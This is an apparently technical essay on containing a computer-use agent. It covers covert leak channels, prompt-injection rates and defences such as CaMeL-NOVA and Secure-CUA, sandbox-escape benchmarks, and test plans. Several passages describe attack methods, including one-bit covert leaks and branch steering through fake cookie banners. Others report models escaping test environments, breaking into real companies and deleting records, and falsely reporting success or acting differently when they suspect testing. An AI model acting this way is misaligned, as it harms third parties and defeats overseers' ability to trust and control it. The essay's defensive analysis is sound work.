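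If the fact is equally likely to be true or false for each route, the leak is at most twice the agent's error rate. The agent got 1.4% of 8,192 test incidents wrong, which limits the leak to about 0.028 bits per message. A receiver could have guessed the fact correctly at most 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, because the agent can leak more only by misrouting more incidents. But it covers only a single message, so a fact that stays the same could leak gradually over many messages.

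The firm's checking program already gives the supplier's form a fixed format, but the agent can still leak one bit by choosing whether to withhold the values. The firm can close this channel too. If the agent hasn't delivered the values in time, the accountant supplies them by hand and the program submits the form at the usual hour, so the supplier receives the same form whatever the agent does.

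A covering note is harder, since Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text. Before letting the agent write one, the firm should check the workbook for facts that a single word could reveal and that could do harm if revealed, such as whether the firm has another supplier or could afford to pay more. It should keep those facts, and any cells from which the agent could work them out, outside the virtual machine.

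## Keeping screen content from steering the agent

The firm's boundary limits what the agent can send, but the agent also reads whatever the supplier's website displays. A page can include advertisements, customer reviews and support messages that outsiders wrote, and the agent receives them in the same screenshot as the form. Any of them could contain an injected instruction.

The agent has to read the page to find the right fields, notice that its login has expired, and see the error message when the site rejects a figure. The strict form of Biba's integrity rules, which stops a trusted program from reading anything less trusted, would leave the agent unable to work.

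A virtual machine doesn't stop instructions injected into screen content from steering the agent. The agent's browser is signed in to the supplier's site, so an injected instruction could lead it to order goods or accept new terms there. At the virtual machine's boundary, that order would look the same as one the accountant wanted.

### How often injections succeed

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios and refines its injections against those same scenarios. The detectors in the table scan what the agent receives for text that looks like an injected instruction. All the models had extended reasoning turned on.

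| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with any success | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios with any success, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |

The rate for Fable 5.1 comes from two successes in 2,800 attempts. Settings also affect the rate, which was 3.57% for Opus 5 with extended reasoning off and no detectors.

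Anthropic considers this test generous to the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with every attempt. But a real attacker can try many targets, for example by sending one email to a thousand inboxes. If attempts were independent and succeeded as often as they did against Fable 5.1, there would be roughly a 50% chance that at least one of the thousand succeeded.

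These rates are much lower than they were at the start of the year. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably similar in size, though Gray Swan may have changed the attacker since.

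The results depend heavily on the attacker. In coding tests, one version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A version that Gray Swan had trained for longer, on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic reports the stronger version only for coding, so 0.07% is not an upper limit on the attack success rate for computer use.

One safeguard can also weaken another. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. The older model was answering in every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the stronger coding test, and in one of the two successful attacks in computer use.

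Gray Swan also maintains a fixed benchmark of attacks that people devised in public competitions. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% of those involving graphical interfaces. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% overall, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Scores can change when the benchmark's contents do. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5, but the September figure, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, is 4.8%.

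A third test allowed 10 attempts in each of 110 browser environments. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. The attacks came from earlier tests on another model, Opus 4.7, so the test didn't measure how well the safeguards stop an attacker who adapts to them.

Other developers publish less. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 reported tests only of injections through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and that Google had published no injection tests for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's figures are a version behind, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new models in November.

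### Trained resistance and detectors

Two kinds of defence contribute to these rates. Developers train models to treat on-screen text as information about the task and to follow only the user's instructions. They also add detectors. Anthropic uses one that inspects incoming content before the model acts on it, and an optional second one that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

Detectors help most when the model is vulnerable. In the stronger coding test, the incoming detector cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. It made no difference in computer use, where the rate was already very low. In an older browser test with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

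Both defences suit almost any task, because the agent can still read the whole screen and change its plans. But neither guarantees that the next attack will fail. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, cites a study in which attackers defeated a combination of two training methods every time and bypassed 12 other such defences about as easily. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

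### A planner that never sees the screen

An alternative is to let screen content supply information without letting it choose what the agent does. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use typed tools such as "send email", does this by having one model write the whole plan before another reads any untrusted data. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues adapt it to graphical interfaces. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, works like this:

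1. The planner, a language model with no access to the screen, receives the user's request. It writes a complete program, with a branch for each situation it expects.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When the program needs to know something about the screen, the interpreter calls a separate vision model, which describes what is there or returns the coordinates of a button.
3. Before an action, another model call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false.
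4. The interpreter uses that answer to select a branch, and carries out the click or typing that the planner wrote there.

The planner never receives the answers. For the supplier's form, it might write a branch for an expired login, another for a cookie banner, and a search for each of the twelve fields. If a review on the page contains an instruction to email the workbook to a stranger, the vision model may read it, but the plan contains no step for sending email and nothing on the page can add one. This property, called control flow integrity, holds even if the injected text completely fools the vision model.

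The plans are long because they have to cover screens the planner can't see. The table compares average plans for AgentDojo, whose tasks use typed tools, with plans for OSWorld's desktop tasks.

| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic version | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

In a given run, about half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that go unused, but they are worth having. On 60 tasks with up to three attempts each, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 and the basic version completed 11. Much of the difference comes from the planner's standing instructions, which explain how to handle recurring problems such as cookie banners and failed clicks.

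The planner's quality matters more than the vision model's. Three very different vision models scored within 3.3 percentage points of one another on the same 60 tasks. Of nine planners tested on a smaller set of 17 tasks, the best, GPT-5, completed 12. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no workable strategy for a complicated application.

The division also helps with confidentiality. A firm could use a provider's strongest model as the planner and run an open vision model on its own machine, so the provider would receive the accountant's request but no screenshots.

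### Counting several attempts as one

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure uses pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five independent attempts succeeds. CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of 109 tasks by that standard and 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt.

The 109 tasks appear to be the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vision model in this test, solved without the defence, since the number matches its published success rate. The 57% figure therefore comes from comparing the best of five protected attempts with what looks like one unprotected attempt. Selecting the tasks this way also excludes any that only the protected agent could solve. The unprotected agent had only 15 steps per task, which helps explain why it scored 37.7% on the full benchmark, compared with the 58.1% published for the same model with 50 steps.

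The same issue affects the reported 19% improvement for a small open model. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the higher figure allows three attempts. On the first attempt the protected version solves about 22.0%, slightly less than the unprotected one. (These three percentages include 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as solved by default.)

Pass@*k* is useful for finding out whether a good plan is within the planner's reach. If every task had the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the score would be

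pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* at 28.4%, five independent attempts would have about an 81% chance of at least one success. The measured 57% is much lower, so the failures are concentrated in tasks the planner repeatedly gets wrong. More attempts still help, and Claude reached about 73% after 20.

A user can benefit from the extra attempts only if something identifies the successful one, which is why Foerster and colleagues describe pass@*k* as an upper bound. OSWorld has a script that checks the result, but the accountant has no such script and can't let the agent submit the supplier's form five times to find out which attempt was right. The planner could write five plans in advance for somebody to choose from, but that person would have to judge them before any had run.

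The defence uses 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent. A version that used the label-tracking system FIDES and wrote its plan one step at a time completed a similar share of tasks, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

### Branch steering

Control flow integrity fixes the available paths through the plan, but the vision model's answers still determine which one the agent takes. In branch steering, an attacker changes what the screen shows so that the vision model gives a false answer and the agent follows a path that suits the attacker. For example, an advertisement might resemble a cookie banner. The plan includes a click to dismiss cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and ends up on another website without departing from the plan.

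Foerster and colleagues tested two checks. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, where an advertisement may be labelled. This stopped a simple static advertisement but failed against more flexible ones that could alter the label. The other check asks a second, independent model whether the answer fits the screen and the original instruction. It had trouble distinguishing false cookie banners from real ones without rejecting legitimate actions. Even the strictest version of this check, which produced many false alarms, was defeated by small changes to an image's pixels. The second model also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

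An attacker who can only influence which branch a plan takes is still much weaker than one who can add instructions. The attack is easiest against routine steps that appear in nearly every plan. To misdirect a bank transfer, the attacker would have to supply several false answers at the right moments and know the plan fairly precisely. The accountant can also read the plan before it runs and remove any branch that looks dangerous.

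### Secure-CUA: committing to one action at a time

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu et al., 2026) shows a further gap in this approach, which is that an agent can follow the correct branch and choose the correct action but still click in the wrong place. In four of five test runs, hostile content on a forum page made the vision model return the position of the wrong button, and the agent downvoted a different post instead of upvoting the intended one.

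An October 2026 system is designed to protect both the choice of action and the click, while letting the agent see enough of the screen to adapt. For example, a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, but the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead.

1. A trusted program covers the untrusted parts of the page, including the review and any advertisements, with labelled placeholders.
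2. The main model looks at the covered page and writes a short program for the next action only. The program specifies what to ask about each covered region, what type of answer to accept, and how the answer may affect the action.
3. The trusted program checks this short program and an interpreter runs it. A separate, isolated model reads the review and answers the questions. A yes-or-no answer, a number or a choice from a fixed list can affect which action the program selects. Free text comes back as a sealed reference, which the program can pass along but not read.
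4. The result is a single action: type the referenced text into Description.
5. Another model finds the Description field on the covered page, and the trusted program checks that the field accepts text.
6. The trusted program inserts the review, carries out the action, and covers the inserted text in later screenshots.

The instruction in the review ends up in the Description field as ordinary text. The main model never reads it.

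Choudhary and colleagues express this as two conditions. Let *T* be the trusted part of the screen and *U* the untrusted part. The agent's action *a* must satisfy

*a* = *f*<sub>act</sub>(*T*, *f*<sub>end</sub>(*U*))

where *f*<sub>end</sub> extracts the permitted information from *U* and *f*<sub>act</sub> uses it to construct the action. The system has to fix both functions before it reads *U*. This condition is called generation integrity. Grounding integrity requires the resulting click or keystroke to reach the object that the action names, whatever *U* contains.

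They prove that if both conditions hold at every step, and every command passes through the trusted program, then both hold throughout any finite run. The proof goes step by step and covers an attacker who changes the page in response to what the agent does. This guarantee is stricter than that of a permission system such as CSAgent, where a rule that lets the agent edit both Title and Description doesn't prevent a review from influencing which one it edits.

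The guarantee holds only if everything an attacker controls is labelled untrusted. In the tests, people wrote the labelling rules by hand for each site. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the site's developer is honest, so they trust its buttons and field names. This is reasonable for a shop owner working on their own site. But the accountant's firm may not trust the supplier. The whole page would then be untrusted, and covering it would hide the form.

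The isolated model can also give a wrong answer. If the program uses it to check whether a message confirms delivery, false text in the message can produce a false "yes", and the agent will then do whatever the program specified for that case. The attacker can influence the decision only in the ways the program allows, but some of those may still be harmful.

### What Secure-CUA costs

Choudhary and colleagues tested normal use, without attackers, on 400 tasks from WebArena, a collection of working copies of websites. The tasks involved a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a site for managing code. The tests used three recent models and five runs of each task.

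| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | About 141 seconds | About 375,000 |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds | 414,000 |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 13.17% | 408 seconds | 182,000 |

The average loss was 1.57 percentage points, but results varied widely by model and site. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did better than the unprotected agent on all four sites, by 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing up the work may leave the main model with less to keep track of on crowded pages. With Claude Opus 5, Secure-CUA did 13.4 points worse than the unprotected agent on one site.

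The gap between Secure-CUA and CaMeL-NOVA is probably real, but it might be smaller if both used the same models. CaMeL-NOVA used GPT-5 as its planner throughout, while Secure-CUA wrote its short programs with newer models. Still, Secure-CUA has an obvious advantage because it can look at the covered page before each action and doesn't have to predict every screen in advance.

Secure-CUA requested untrusted information in 19.6% of its short programs, or 11 times per task on average. Nearly half of those requests were for free text, so a defence that returned only numbers and fixed choices would have prevented a lot of ordinary work. The biggest drawback is that tasks take about three times as long as they do without protection. Secure-CUA has run only on websites, and a desktop application that draws its contents as a single picture would be harder to divide into trusted and untrusted parts.

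### Planning to need fewer approvals

Prudentia, a system from Microsoft researchers, addresses a different problem, which is how often an agent has to stop and ask a person. It builds on FIDES, which puts data labelled untrusted into sealed variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading them. The planner may open a variable if it needs the contents, but its own context then becomes untrusted, and a person must approve each consequential action from that point.

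FIDES doesn't give its planner these rules, so the planner sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily and triggers a series of approvals. Prudentia gives the planner the rules and the current labels, and requires it to justify opening a variable and list the actions it expects to take next. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data before reading it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

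*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures this with TCR@*k*, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini and no limit on approvals, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

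This way of counting also corrects an unfair comparison in earlier papers, which reported that defences of this kind reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Those papers counted a task as failed if the defence required approval, but compared this with an unprotected agent that could take any action without approval.

On WASP, a test of injections in web pages, attackers diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, and neither required the planner to read untrusted text. The agent also received each page as structured text, so the result doesn't show how well the labels would work on screenshots.

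When the planner must read untrusted text, protection depends on the person's judgment. For their AgentDojo results, the researchers assumed that a person would reject any harmful action, although they acknowledge that frequent requests lead to careless approvals. Endorsing a whole web page seems riskier, because the agent may read text that the person doesn't notice.

### Choosing among the defences

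| Defence | Guarantee against injected content | Main loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | None | Little, since the agent can still read and do anything |
| Detectors | None | False alarms, which tend to increase as the detector covers more attacks |
| CaMeL-NOVA | The agent takes only actions that the planner wrote beforehand | Many more failed tasks, especially on the first attempt |
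| Secure-CUA | Untrusted content affects each action only in ways fixed beforehand, and can't redirect a click | Slower work, and labelling rules for every site |
| Prudentia | Untrusted data can't lead to a consequential action without a person's approval | Interruptions when the planner has to read untrusted text |

The last three guarantees protect against attackers who put content on the screen, but not against a planner that makes a mistake or pursues its own aims. If the planner misunderstands the request and plans to paste the whole column, Secure-CUA will paste it into the correct field. The firm therefore still needs to keep the workbook outside the virtual machine and check the twelve values.

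Trained resistance and detectors can run alongside any of the other defences, and they may be all the firm has on an unfamiliar site. The firm can better protect the monthly form by having somebody write and review the plan once, then reusing it. The checking program can also find each field by its identifier in the page instead of relying on a vision model. Injected text then can't mislead a model while the program fills in the form, because no model is reading the page. If the supplier redesigns the page, the program should stop and alert the accountant rather than let the agent look for the fields.

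## Testing whether containment holds

The accountant's firm now has a design, but it could fail in ordinary ways. Somebody may leave a shared folder connected, the checking program may accept a value it should reject, or the agent may find a way out that nobody listed. Tests have to show that the boundary exists as described, that the known channels are closed or as slow as claimed, and that a capable agent stays inside. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. For instance, if the agent never tries to reach a forbidden website, the firm hasn't learned whether its network rules would have stopped it.

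### How developers tested a covert channel

Developers seeking class B2 or higher had to report how well their remedies against covert channels worked. Gligor distinguishes this testing from estimating bandwidth, which gives an upper limit before the developer has done anything about the channel and can rest on engineering judgment. A test has to measure the finished system with the remedy in place.

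The plan for testing each channel had three parts, as Gligor explained in *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation in Trusted Systems* (1993):

- The test condition is the claim to check. For a closed channel, the claim is that no information gets through. For a slowed channel, it is that the measured bandwidth stays below a stated limit.
- The test data describe how to set up the sender and receiver, which values to use and what result to expect.
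- The coverage analysis explains why the test accounts for every way of using the channel.

One example is a channel in Secure Xenix that depends on whether a directory is empty. The developers had added a delay to refused deletions, so a refusal took 3.02 seconds and a successful deletion took 0.18 seconds. The predicted limit was 0.566 bits per second with the delay and 2.8 without it. Two test programs sent the eight bits of the letter "c" between security levels at a measured 0.5 bits per second, so the system passed the test.

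This result is consistent with the delay working, but it doesn't show that 0.566 is the most the channel could carry. The test message had equal numbers of zeros and ones, and Millen's method gave a higher figure for what appears to be the same channel.

Testing every combination of calls was harder. If *V* system calls can view a variable and *A* calls can alter it, they can form up to *V* × *A* channels. Covering them all on a Unix-like system would take about 3,000 test programs, many of them redundant, which Gligor considered impractical. The guide instead recommends testing one example of each channel and analysing the code to show that the remedy covers the rest. For the directory channel, the analysis took one sentence because only one program reads the variable.

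Results also had to be repeatable. The evaluators used the developer's own configuration, and the records had to be detailed enough for someone else to duplicate it exactly. The developer had to test again after any change to the trusted computing base. For class B2 and above, a government team also tried to break in, starting with the most serious and easiest attacks.

### A test plan for the agent's virtual machine

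The same approach works for much of the accountant's boundary statement. A plan might include the tests below, where "marker" means a harmless, unusual string that the tester can search for later.

| Claim | Test | Expected result | What the coverage analysis should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine shares no clipboard or folders with the desktop | Put a marker on each side and search for it on the other | Neither marker crosses | Every sharing feature of the virtual machine software |
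| The network reaches only the supplier and the model's provider | From the agent's own account, try both permitted addresses and a forbidden one that the firm controls | Only the permitted addresses answer | Every network connection, including the service that looks up addresses |
| The supplier receives twelve approved values, once | Try an extra value, a changed value and a second submission on a copy of the form | The checking program rejects all three | Every way to submit the form |
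| The agent can't affect the order or pace of the entries | Vary the agent's speed and record what arrives at the copy | The order and timing stay the same | Page requests as well as form fields |
| Nothing survives the job | Put a marker in the agent's notes, finish the job and start another | The new session contains no marker | Backups, saved copies of the machine and the provider's memory features |

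The forbidden address must be reachable from outside the containment. Otherwise the test could pass because the address was out of service or the whole network was down.

Ordinary scripts can run all of these tests and should get the same result each time. A model is less repeatable, since it may act differently on two runs of the same task, and its provider may replace it with a new version. The firm therefore has to report an agent's conduct as a rate, along with the number of runs. If an agent stays inside in all of *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of escape is

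1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

Ruling out a containment failure rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to the model, settings and kinds of task tested.

### Benchmarks of conduct

Most published safety benchmarks for computer-use agents test what the agent does without testing the machine around it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) summarises three of them. OS-Harm covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and harm that the agent causes unprompted. RiOSWorld distinguishes risks in the user's instructions from risks in the environment, and OS-BLIND gives agents harmless instructions in risky circumstances. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) lists OS-Harm and RiOSWorld as tests that run on virtual-machine desktops, and WASP as one that runs in a browser.

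The table gives recent results for four benchmarks. The RedTeamCUA scores come from *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026), a paper on a model of that name. Microsoft researchers reported the WASP range for unprotected agents.

| Benchmark | Where the agent works | What the score counts | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Web pages | Cases in which an injection diverts the agent | 14.6% to 61.1% | Conduct |
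| RedTeamCUA | Websites combined with a desktop | Successful injections | Claude Opus 4.8: 0.7%; GPT-5.5: 15.6%; Qwen-CUA: 16.4%; Qwen-3.7: 36.6% | Conduct |
| OSGuard | OSWorld desktops | Harmless tasks that the agent completes unsafely | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 37.8% | Conduct |
| SandboxEscapeBench | Deliberately weakened containers | Tasks in which the model escapes at least once | Claude Mythos Preview: 100% | Ability to break a weak boundary |

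In the RedTeamCUA results, greater resistance to injection did not come with lower task completion. Opus 4.8 also completed the most tasks (80.7%), and Qwen-3.7 completed the fewest (70.5%).

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is the most relevant to an agent that simply makes mistakes. It took 40 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and made 45 harder versions by changing the machine but not the instructions. For example, an agent told to clear the user's YouTube history finds other browsing history that it should keep. After each run, a program checks the state of the machine, including whether files still have the same contents and whether protected content has leaked.

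The agent, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, finished all 45 tasks but broke a safety condition in 17 of them. It did worst on tasks where it could delete or overwrite something. A test of task completion alone would have given it a perfect score. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also had a second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, review each action before it happened. On a separate set of 324 labelled actions, it judged 79.9% correctly, the best of the four reviewers they tried. On the 58 actions from the harder tasks, the four reviewers got only 43.1% to 56.9% right. During live runs, the review turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. This left 15 unsafe runs, and the number of safe runs stayed at 28. A reviewing model is therefore a poor substitute for the firm's checking program,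 which only has to compare twelve values.

To run its own tests with OSGuard's method, the firm can put a marker in every cell the supplier shouldn't receive, then search for the markers in everything that leaves the machine. This would detect a pasted column, but not a price the agent had reworded or rounded.

### Benchmarks of sandbox strength

SandboxEscapeBench, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can break out of a container. It has 18 tasks, each with a known kind of weakness, such as a wrong setting, excessive privileges or a kernel flaw. The model is told to escape, and it types commands instead of using a graphical interface. Each container sits inside a virtual machine, so a model that gets out is still enclosed. The model succeeds if it retrieves a secret string from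 a file in the virtual machine.

In the first round, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, but neither escaped at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, escaped at least once in every task. Marchand and colleagues compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, which is probably the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 of 18). However, Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens per attempt and Opus 4.5 only 2.5 million, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models.

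The researchers added the weaknesses themselves, so these scores show that a capable agent will probably find a common mistake if it looks for one. They don't measure the strength of a well-configured container. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary container isolation as insufficient by default, and they cite British government guidance that recommends a virtual machine as the minimum. This advice supports the firm's choice of a virtual machine, but the benchmark doesn't cover escapes from virtual machines or leaks through shared hardware.

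Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and many attempts cost about a dollar, so a failure to escape on a small budget doesn't rule out a weakness in the containment. A model may also fail because it refuses or stops early. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, far fewer than the older GPT-5. It stopped before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained language resembling a refusal. The cause of the drop is unknown, so the low score isn't reliable evidence that the model couldn't escape.

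Researchers also need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the model's own report. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported success in 86.7% of its failed attempts. The secret string made those reports easy to reject.

During development, models found four ways out that Marchand and colleagues hadn't intended, including default login details left in the outer virtual machine. The researchers discovered these by reading transcripts of successful escapes, and then closed them. An accountant's firm could leave similar openings, since even specialists building a containment test did.

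Commercial test environments have flaws too. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

SandboxEval comes closer to what the firm needs because it tests the containment itself. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while an open-source AI safety testing framework runs untrusted code written by a model. A version for desktop agents would also have to cover the clipboard, other windows and simulated input devices.

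### RecreationWorld: isolation declared system by system

*RECREATIONWORLD*, which Alibaba published in September 2026, is a good example of how to describe a boundary. Its agents, which can operate a graphical interface and write code, must rebuild an application by using a working copy of it. An agent could cheat by finding the original source code online or reading the hidden tests, so the paper describes the isolation separately for each system.

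| System | Limit on the network | What remains open or unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | The agent's account can reach only its own machine and the model | The limit may not hold if the agent gains another account's privileges |
| macOS | The whole system blocks everything except local traffic, the model, address lookups and a control connection | The permitted connections |
| Windows | The firewall blocks outgoing traffic except to the model and, if necessary, for address lookups | The block on a forbidden address, when no suitable test address is available |
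| Android | Alibaba has not confirmed a filter on outgoing traffic | Network isolation as a whole |
| Web | The agent works on a separate network with no route out, and probes of public addresses confirm this | Relays to the model and the reference website |

On every system, a probe runs before the work starts to check that the agent can't read protected files and can write to its workspace. It runs under the agent's own identity because a probe under an administrator's account wouldn't show what the agent could reach. If the probe fails, Alibaba treats this as an infrastructure fault and doesn't score the model.

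Alibaba says its measures on Android reduce exposure but don't establish "hard network isolation". Someone who read only that all five systems were isolated might trust the Android version with data it can't protect. Even the stronger versions are designed to prevent cheating rather than keep secrets, and they all leave the connection to the model open.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

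In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its test environments were not isolated as it had believed. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Anthropic found three incidents dating back to April in exercises conducted with Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

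In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a wrong setting gave it access. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
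| Claude Mythos 5 | It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | It broke into outside systems but stopped when it realised they were real. |
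| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. |

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Running a probe like Alibaba's before each exercise would probably have revealed the open connection. Instead, the models were told in their instructions that a boundary existed, and nobody discovered the mistake for months.

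The affected runs were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the January incident was discovered only when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A network traffic log kept outside the test environment would have been a more direct way to identify runs that had reached the internet.

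Ordinary testing can miss such behaviour because it is rare. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

OpenAI's models broke out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's found the connection already open (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*). A check beforehand can find an open connection but may well miss an unknown flaw, so the firm also needs to monitor the agent while it works and have a way to stop it.

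Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. Checking the network settings wouldn't have prevented this, because they were as the testers intended. The testers needed a narrower boundary or a better-behaved model.

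Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Graphical control seems to have played little part in the Anthropic incidents. The models acted through tool calls in cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out an attack. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an office agent would misbehave. But an agent that clicks and types depends on the same kind of network settings, which can be misconfigured in the same way.

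### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic's first account blamed the incidents mainly on operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

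Anthropic reran the models from partway through the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until that evidence became unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

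Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their results don't show how they would have acted in a real one.

In November, Anthropic reported results for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because the sandbox was weakened, these rates measure the models' conduct rather than the strength of containment.

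Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of runs. If it misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't, the measured rate is

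*r* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

With *s* at 96%, a model that misbehaved in half of the runs in which it suspected nothing would add only two percentage points to the measured rate. The 3.1% and 96% figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined to calculate *b*. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. But we can learn little about *b* from a low measured rate when *s* is so high.

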